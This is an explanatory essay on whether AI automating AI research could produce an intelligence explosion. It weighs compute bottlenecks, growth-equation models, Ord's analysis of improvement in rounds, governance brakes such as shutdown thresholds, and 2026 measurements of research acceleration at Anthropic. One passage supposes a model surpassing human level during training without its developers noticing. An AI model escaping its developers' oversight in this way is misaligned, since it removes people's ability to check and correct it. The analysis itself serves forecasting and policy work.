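Naam's claim that progress isn't accelerating is also open to dispute, because it depends on how progress is measured and whether it is plotted against time or spending. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated over time, while each unit of progress has cost more in research spending. Both can be true if spending grows fast enough. Plotting progress against spending is better for judging whether the loop could keep going on fixed resources, and plotting it against time is better for judging how long people have to prepare. The measure of progress matters because, as with chess ratings, a steady gain in points may correspond to a steady doubling of something else, such as the length of the tasks AI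 can complete. Since Naam wrote, the evaluation organisation METR has reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI caused most of it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They argue that its effects on the economy and society will take decades to arrive, even if AI methods improve quickly, because those effects depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. This could hold even if Lambert and Naam were wrong about research, since hospitals and courts would still take time to adapt to new models. The argument offers less reassurance about an AI that acts without waiting for institutions to adopt it.

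People can expect gradual progress without ruling out an intelligence explosion. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Someone who thinks this is far more likely to take decades might still give Patel's forecast a one-in-ten chance, which is large enough to plan for.

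### The compute bottleneck

The most precise version of the gradual view is about computing power, or compute. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher usually has to train models with and without it and compare them. A researcher who thinks faster still has to wait for the chips to finish the training.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 90 thinking and writing code and 10 waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so it goes about five times as fast. If AI does that part instantly, the project takes 10 days and goes ten times as fast. That is the limit, because better thinking can't shorten the wait. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. But once research reaches the limit, a smarter AI no longer makes it faster, so each improvement in AI stops speeding up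 the next.

This example assumes that thinking can't replace experiments at all. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like lorries and drivers, and substitutes if one can at least partly replace the other. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. If it is below one, they are complements, and output hits a ceiling when only one of them grows, but if it is above one, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. The table shows how research output changes if AI multiplies the supply of research labour while compute for experiments stays fixed, starting from a point where both inputs count equally.

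| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times the output | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor in AI research. They show that if it is below one, software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, a possibility they find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion is possible but depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

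Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using a lot more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well into the range where an intelligence explosion is possible.

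They then tried a second model, in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models were growing so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute got cheaper. With the same data, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the second model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the case in the top row of the table.

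Neither estimate is very reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated the price of compute differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is in the range for complements rather than substitutes.

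Later work hasn't settled the matter. Whitfill and Wu also worked with Cunningham and colleagues on a paper that lists experimental compute as one possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, data, and the compute for training and running models. The group asks AI companies to publish how they divide research spending among these inputs. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute mixed. In their reading, the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow that fast.

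### How the bottlenecks might give way

The tenfold limit holds only while a tenth of the work remains slow. If AI learns to do half of that tenth, the limit rises to twentyfold, and if only 1% of the work remains, it rises to a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this process for tasks that only people can do. When AI takes over the other tasks, all the researchers can concentrate on the ones that remain. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and a tenth of them can be done only by people, the limit is exactly tenfold. The limit is higher if a project can partly make up for less of one task with more of another. At the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, it is about 370-fold for the same remaining tenth, provided that AI labour is unlimited.

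The size of the share of research that only people can do matters less than how fast it shrinks. Using the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests of AI, Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the time a task takes a person is a good measure of how hard it is for AI. Choosing a research question, for example, may take a person only an afternoon and still be beyond AI.

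In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires rapid improvement in efficiency, meaning the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of compute. Otherwise a company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it answers the objection about human tasks but not the one about experiments.

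One reply to the experiment bottleneck is that better ideas reduce the compute experiments need. A good researcher runs fewer useless tests, or tests an idea on a small model and predicts what will happen on a large one. If a test a thousandth of the size gives the same information, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute it would have used for one. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second model, but note that a saving of fixed size doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion occurs. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

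Some evidence suggests that more thinking helps. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 used its experimental compute more efficiently when it spent more effort on reasoning. The highest effort setting was 1.38 times as efficient as the next highest, and its total cost was 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the highest setting may not have improved efficiency.

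Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, shows why choosing better tests might not be enough for rapid progress. In his model, intelligence determines which hypothesis an agent tests next, but a test always takes the same time. An agent that always picks the best test can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random, however hard the problem. In his simulations, even the perfect agent took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are quick. AI research is digital, but its largest tests can be slow, and Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one,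 or by training more efficiently, though nobody knows how much time this can save.

### Natural and deliberate brakes

If bottlenecks slow progress anyway, there is less need to slow it deliberately. Governments could watch how increasingly capable systems fail and adjust the rules in response. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar conclusion, and would make society's resilience to harm the main aim of AI policy. But gradual progress can still lead to very capable AI. Noah Smith, who is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, writes in an introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one.

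Regulators could also use a bottleneck to slow AI progress. If compute and research labour are complements, limiting the chips available for experiments would slow progress even at a company with unlimited AI researchers, but if they are substitutes, the limit would achieve less because the company could make up for some of the missing experiments with more thought. The elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate therefore matters as much to people who want to slow AI down as to forecasters.

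Tadepalli suggests acting on efficiency instead. In the model, reducing the return on efficiency research by about 6% would prevent an explosion at the central estimate, but the cut would have to be about 60% at the top of the estimated range. Efficiency gains are also harder to police than chips, because they can consist of a few lines of code and every customer wants cheaper AI. Luuk favours compulsory approval for critical steps. In one of his digital simulations, this reduced a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because an agent that wastes almost no time on bad ideas loses proportionally more by waiting for permission.

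A drawback of relying on natural bottlenecks to slow self-improvement is that nobody controls when they end. A human bottleneck disappears once AI can do the remaining tasks, and an experimental one weakens if small tests become good enough. Whitfill and Wu also hold the stock of chips fixed in their calculations, whereas companies keep buying more. Self-improvement that depends on compute would therefore go as fast as companies could add chips, limited only by manufacturing, electricity and money.

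## The view that the loop can become explosive, and what generation time does to it

People who expect recursive self-improvement to become explosive mostly accept that good ideas get harder to find, but they think AI could add research effort faster than the difficulty rises. Economists already had an equation for comparing these two rates, and since 2025 several groups have put numbers into it. Ord has since shown that the outcome also depends on how long each round of improvement takes, which the equation omits.

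### Returns on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats Good's intelligence explosion as a question about investment. A mind does mental work that produces a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which can then do more mental work. Whether the process fizzles or explodes depends on how large the return on that work is and how it changes as the mind improves.

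Some of his evidence came from human evolution. A large brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy and makes birth dangerous. Natural selection still enlarged our ancestors' brains to more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the benefits of a larger brain must have continued to outweigh these drawbacks. Our ancestors also couldn't use their intelligence to design better brains, whereas an AI that does AI research would help design its successors.

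This suggests that returns stayed positive over a threefold range of brain size, but not that they rose. The return was also in surviving children, and larger brains may have produced it by helping people outwit each other, which is of little use for designing chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's view that an explosion could last "months or years, or days or seconds", a range too wide to plan around. Yudkowsky thought the next step was for each side to write down its assumptions about returns as curves, so that others could check them against history.

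### The growth equation

The recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets how productive the researchers are. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.25, each time the software's efficiency doubles, the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it falls by about 16%.

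With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps falling, and a company can sustain it only by hiring. AI changes this by supplying the labour. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, *C*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many copies, so *L* equals *C* times *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

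Growth is explosive if the exponent on *A* is greater than 1, that is, if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. With the values above, growth becomes about 27% faster with every doubling.

Small differences in the exponent eventually matter a great deal. The table shows how many times better the software becomes if it starts out improving at 100% a year.

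| Exponent | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 10 | 19 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 20 | 55 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 98 | 3,125 | Infinite |

An explosion can be decades away even when the exponent is above 1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the time to divergence as 1/(r(p − 1)) for software that starts at a level of 1, where r is the starting growth rate and p is the exponent. At a starting rate of 100% a year, an exponent of 1.2 gives five years and an exponent of 1.02 gives fifty. With the lower exponent, starting ten times as fast would reduce the time to five years.

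The value of λ may be lower for AI researchers than for people, because the extra labour would come from a very large number of copies working at once. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* concludes that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research.

### What the models give

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that once AI does all software research, the returns to that research may be high enough for progress to accelerate, even without more chips. This depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

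Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The best data come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. They double that figure because more efficient training also allows a more capable model to be trained, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns usually worsen as a field matures.

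Each adjustment is defensible, but together they leave the result very close to the threshold. Without the doubling for more capable models, the same steps would put *r* well below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that range from below 1 to above it. It attributes the wide uncertainty to the available measures of research effort and software progress, which are very imperfect.

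These models also include the compute bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and experimental compute are equally important to progress and can partly replace each other. This halves the contribution of λ, so with their median values the exponent on *A* is 1.05, compared with 1.35 if research needed only labour. They set the elasticity of substitution at 1, the lowest value that avoids a ceiling.

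Their simulations begin when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assume that this 900-fold increase in labour makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses to understand the results or check that they are safe. In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates (the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT) happens within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress does. In about 40%, at least three years of progress happens within four months, and in about 10%, at least ten years does.

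Most of this speed comes from a one-off eightfold speed-up when the AI researchers start work, rather than from the loop. With every input at its median, the time software takes to double drops from three months to 11 days when they start. Feedback then shortens it only to about 10 days, after which it lengthens again as the software approaches its limits. Three years of progress takes roughly ten months. Davidson and Houlden chose the eightfold figure after looking at interviews with five AI researchers, estimates from other forecasters and the growth equation itself. Feedback matters much more at the top of their range, where *r* is 3.6 and each doubling at first takes 14% less time than the one before.

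The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an explosion to depend mainly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates whether AI research would keep accelerating if only taste improved. In the median case it wouldn't, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 70% as long as the one before.

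To compare these percentages, suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, all the doublings, however many there are, would fit within ten months. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, ten doublings would take about six and a half years. The full model gives faster takeoffs than this comparison suggests because it also includes growing compute and better coding.

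Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance of going from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three years. His median is therefore between one and three years. The model alone, with his inputs, gives 26% and 43%. He raised both figures partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

The agreement between these forecasts and the earlier ones is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. Davidson and Houlden used estimates from *AI 2027* when they chose their initial speed-up, and both groups had to fill large gaps in the data with judgement.

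### Improvement in rounds

In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, and any gain immediately starts to speed up the next. Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds. A better training method doesn't help with research until somebody has used it to train a model and put that model to work.

If the exponent is 2 and capability starts at 1, initially growing at a rate of 100% a year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the gains instead arrive only at the end of each year, capability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than three million after five. Growth is still extraordinarily fast, but capability is finite at every date.

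Ord distinguishes super-exponential growth, whose percentage rate keeps rising, from singular growth, which would also reach infinity at a finite date. The two are easy to confuse because in the simple power-law equation, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Under other equations, growth can be super-exponential without being singular, even without rounds. If capability, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A* times log *A*, for instance, it eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. This could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the research community grew.

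Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, growth is singular if and only if the total duration of all the rounds is finite and the total gain is infinite.

The first condition is necessary because capability starts at a finite level and each round adds a finite gain, so it is still finite after any finite number of rounds, however large the gains. Capability can therefore reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then, which requires their durations to have a finite total. The second condition is necessary because capability can never rise by more than the total of its gains.

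The two conditions are also enough. Because the gains add up without limit, capability passes any given level, however high, after some finite number of rounds. Those rounds all finish before the date at which the total duration runs out, so capability passes every level before that date.

Growth can be singular only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting this condition. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. The total grows without limit, so growth can't be singular. If the rounds instead take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, all of them together take about 1.64 years. Singular growth is then possible, even if every round adds the same small amount.

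Most discussions of an explosion focus on how much each generation of AI improves on the last. Under Ord's theorem, growth can become singular even with dwindling gains per generation, provided that each generation takes less time than the last and these times shorten quickly enough. If they don't, even astronomical gains per generation can't make growth singular.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

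Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model of this kind in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite in the model.

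The example assumes that every step in making a faster computer, including building the factories, speeds up along with the thinking. If no round could take less than three months, the first four doublings would happen on the same dates as before, and each later one would take three months.

| Years from the start | Speed in Solomonoff's example | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the original | 2 times |
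| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The floor turns a singularity into steady exponential growth of sixteenfold a year. This would still be fast, since computers had previously needed eight years to improve that much, but each doubling would take as long as the one before.

Ord thinks some floor is very likely, because every loop includes steps that take a minimum amount of time. A floor rules out a singularity, but growth can still accelerate, depending on how much each round improves capability. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth becomes exponential. If the factor itself keeps rising, growth can remain super-exponential even with rounds of constant length, as in the example that reached three million in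 five years.

Ord combines these effects into a possible history of an explosion:

- **Human research.** Capability grows exponentially at a rate set by people.
- **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
- **Machine speed.** Rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
- **Saturation.** Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows down.

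An explosion could stop short of the highest intelligence that physics allows, because silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data could each reach their limits earlier. Two explosions could therefore end at quite different levels. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the efficiency of AI training could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion after AI takes over research. They get this by comparing AI with human learning and then guessing how far human learning is from the best possible. They call the estimate massively uncertain, and no recorded improvement comes close to such a factor.

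They also looked at whether retraining would slow an explosion. In one version of their model, AI developers use some of the software gains to speed up training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The results hardly change. However, this version assumes that training can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, which Ord doubts. If software doubled every 11 days, as in their median case, a three-month training run would last as long as eight doublings. Researchers could still use some of the improvements immediately, such as by running existing models more cheaply, but any that required a new model would have to wait.

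The AI Futures group found a larger effect when it began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters thought the model might also be missing other delays of this kind, so in a quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months between AI that can do all of a company's coding and AI that matches top experts at almost everything.

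### Why early data can't settle the question

The two columns in Solomonoff's example are identical for the first 3.75 years. During that time, nobody could have told from the computers' speed alone which path they were on. They would have had to know how short a round could get.

Ord shows that, in general, whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, so returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. For example, if people still do a tenth of the research, the exponent may be below 1 today and rise once AI takes over that tenth. An exponent above 1 may fall once training can't get any shorter.

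Accelerating growth doesn't settle whether the loop is explosive either. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never reach infinity, though earlier economic models might suggest that it would. It would still increase about 310-fold in a year, so the distinction may not reassure people living through it.

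This is a problem for Jafari and colleagues, who propose that AI companies estimate the exponent from their own records of computing power, data and benchmark scores. They suggest certifying the process as safe when the exponent is low and shutting the process down automatically when the exponent crosses a threshold. A rising exponent would be a useful warning, but a low one doesn't show that the process will stay safe unless the equation also holds for systems nobody has built yet. Measurements of AI capability are also too noisy to show reliably whether the exponent is above or below 1. Ord recommends also looking at how the exponent is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times could fall.

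### What to count as intelligence

As with chess ratings, progress that looks linear on one scale can look exponential on another. Changing the scale also changes the exponent in the growth equation. If capability grows exponentially, the exponent is 1 when the equation is written for capability and 0 when it is written for the logarithm of capability. Jafari and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that rescaling the underlying scores doesn't change the exponent.

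Ord finds that the test for singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm goes to infinity at the same date. So people who disagree about whether to measure chess skill by ratings or by the odds of winning can still agree on whether the measure would become infinite.

But some measures can become infinite without anything very dramatic happening. An AI that gets 90% of its tasks right averages one mistake in every ten tasks. At 99% it averages one in a hundred, and at 99.9% one in a thousand. At 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

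METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, behaves somewhat like this. It could become infinite for routine computer work while AI is still poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. The 2025 AI Futures model used this measure to forecast when AI would be able to do all of a company's coding, and assumed that the horizon would eventually become infinite. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one input, which controls whether growth in the time horizon accelerates, could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. These dates concern the start of takeoff rather than its speed, but they show how much a forecast can depend on the assumed shape of one curve. The AI Futures group now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

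Efficiency has a similar problem as a measure. The growth equation describes a company that can run ever more AI labour on the same chips. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", because many copies of an AI needn't be cleverer than one. This description may understate the effect, since the copies could also work on building a cleverer AI. But Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not produce good judgement in fields where a computer can't check the answer.

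### Whether takeoff could still take minutes or days

Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. If each round of the loop doubles capability, a thousandfold improvement takes ten rounds. That is two and a half years if a round takes three months, ten days if it takes one day, and an hour if it takes six minutes. To go from three months to one day, developers would have to make the whole cycle of designing, training and testing a model about ninety times as fast. They could use efficiency gains to shorten the cycle, but would then have less left over to make the model more capable.

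The same limit applies to the example in Bostrom's book, where the third doubling after crossover takes 2.7 months and later ones take less. If each doubling required a three-month training run, the acceleration would end by the third.

The forecasts also fit a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, which Bostrom considered likely too. Davidson and Houlden describe their results as more conservative than Bostrom's. They think AI progress, averaged over a year, could be more than ten times as fast as it is now, but not thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI. Lifland's median of one to three years is well outside Bostrom's range for a fast takeoff. These forecasts describe how fast AI could improve if nobody deliberately slowed it down.

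A takeoff of days remains possible if one round delivers most of the gain. Ord's theorem does not limit how much a single round can gain, and Davidson and Houlden warn that their smooth curves leave out radical breakthroughs. Such a jump would usually take at least as long as one training run, because a human-level AI would first have to design and train its successor. The exception is a model that passes human level partway through its own training and is far beyond it by the end. The whole takeoff would then happen within one round, and the developers would notice only if they were testing the model while it trained.

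## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

Measurements from 2026 show faster progress, at least at Anthropic, and AI probably caused much of the speedup. They don't yet show self-reinforcing acceleration, which an intelligence explosion would require.

Three claims are easily confused: that AI progress has sped up, that AI caused the speedup, and that the speedup feeds on itself. Suppose the best score on a capability index was rising by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. Progress is faster, but the reason might be a bigger budget for chips. AI caused the increase only if the score would have kept rising by about 10 points a year without AI's help. Even then, AI might double the pace only once, leaving it at 20 points a year. The speedup feeds on itself only if the AI systems produced by the faster research raise the pace again, to 30 points a year and then 45, without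 a matching increase in staff or chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks between August and October on the assessment, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

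METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the public part of the calculation, METR compared how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

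The figure also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimate to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company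 would rather keep its AI systems that do research than a team of the best human researchers. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

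In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had given a slightly lower figure, writing that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains (Benzinga, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

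### Other explanations for the doubling

AI progress had already accelerated once, before AI could do much research. On Epoch AI's index, the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers started training models to reason at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's scores show no acceleration that year, but they show one of similar size in late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same change in training later. If so, each company has roughly doubled its pace once, and coding agents aren't needed to explain the second doubling.

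This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers and its view that something besides AI was a factor in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is mainly responsible for the pace now, but the reasons for that judgement are redacted.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it really has doubled the pace of progress:

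1. Capability grows through both more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times.
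3. At twice the pace, researchers also use up the easy ideas twice as fast, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that it now has to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to tenfold. But a tenfold speed-up means that a researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and talking in one day. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to doubt that AI caused the whole doubling.

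### Code, surveys and trials

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* contains the most detailed figures on what happens inside a company.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Employees' estimates of their own output (130 people, March 2026) | Median of about 4 times what they would produce without AI | People tend to overestimate this |
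| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | Depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Another copy of Claude judges success |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did (129 cases) | 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked cases where the researcher had gone off course |

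The test with the training code shows a real gain in skill, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach even a fourfold improvement. The last row is easier to misread because it leaves out another 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well. On those, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Lines of code are a weak measure of research progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. When code is easy to produce, people also use it for less valuable work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have assigned a person to spend that long on them, so they didn't save four years of research. More code can also create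 a backlog elsewhere, as it did at Anthropic, where people couldn't review it fast enough.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, thinks the eightfold increase in code is still informative. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could only double their output of both even if code took no time to write, so an eightfold increase means the proportions must have changed. If code can partly replace other work, with an elasticity of substitution of one, eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. In every standard economic model Kwa (2026) tried, each researcher's work sped up by a factor of more than two. This assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. One reader replied to Kwa that easier coding had let their team test more product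 ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

Asking people directly has other problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the employees' claim, taken literally, means Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff did four hours of work every hour. The essay calls that very unlikely. METR (2026), which runs such surveys itself, says respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

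A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions by randomly assigning which tasks they may do with AI. But when METR (2026) ran a new one, developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial may understate its effect.

### Time horizons and pretraining loss

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. It previously doubled every seven months, growing a little over threefold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

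This supports those who expect rapid progress, but a constant doubling time means steady exponential growth. A self-reinforcing loop would keep shortening the doubling time. It did shorten around 2024, but the difference between Anthropic's figure of roughly four months in June and METR's 3.6 months in November is too small to show that it is shortening now, especially since METR changed the tasks.

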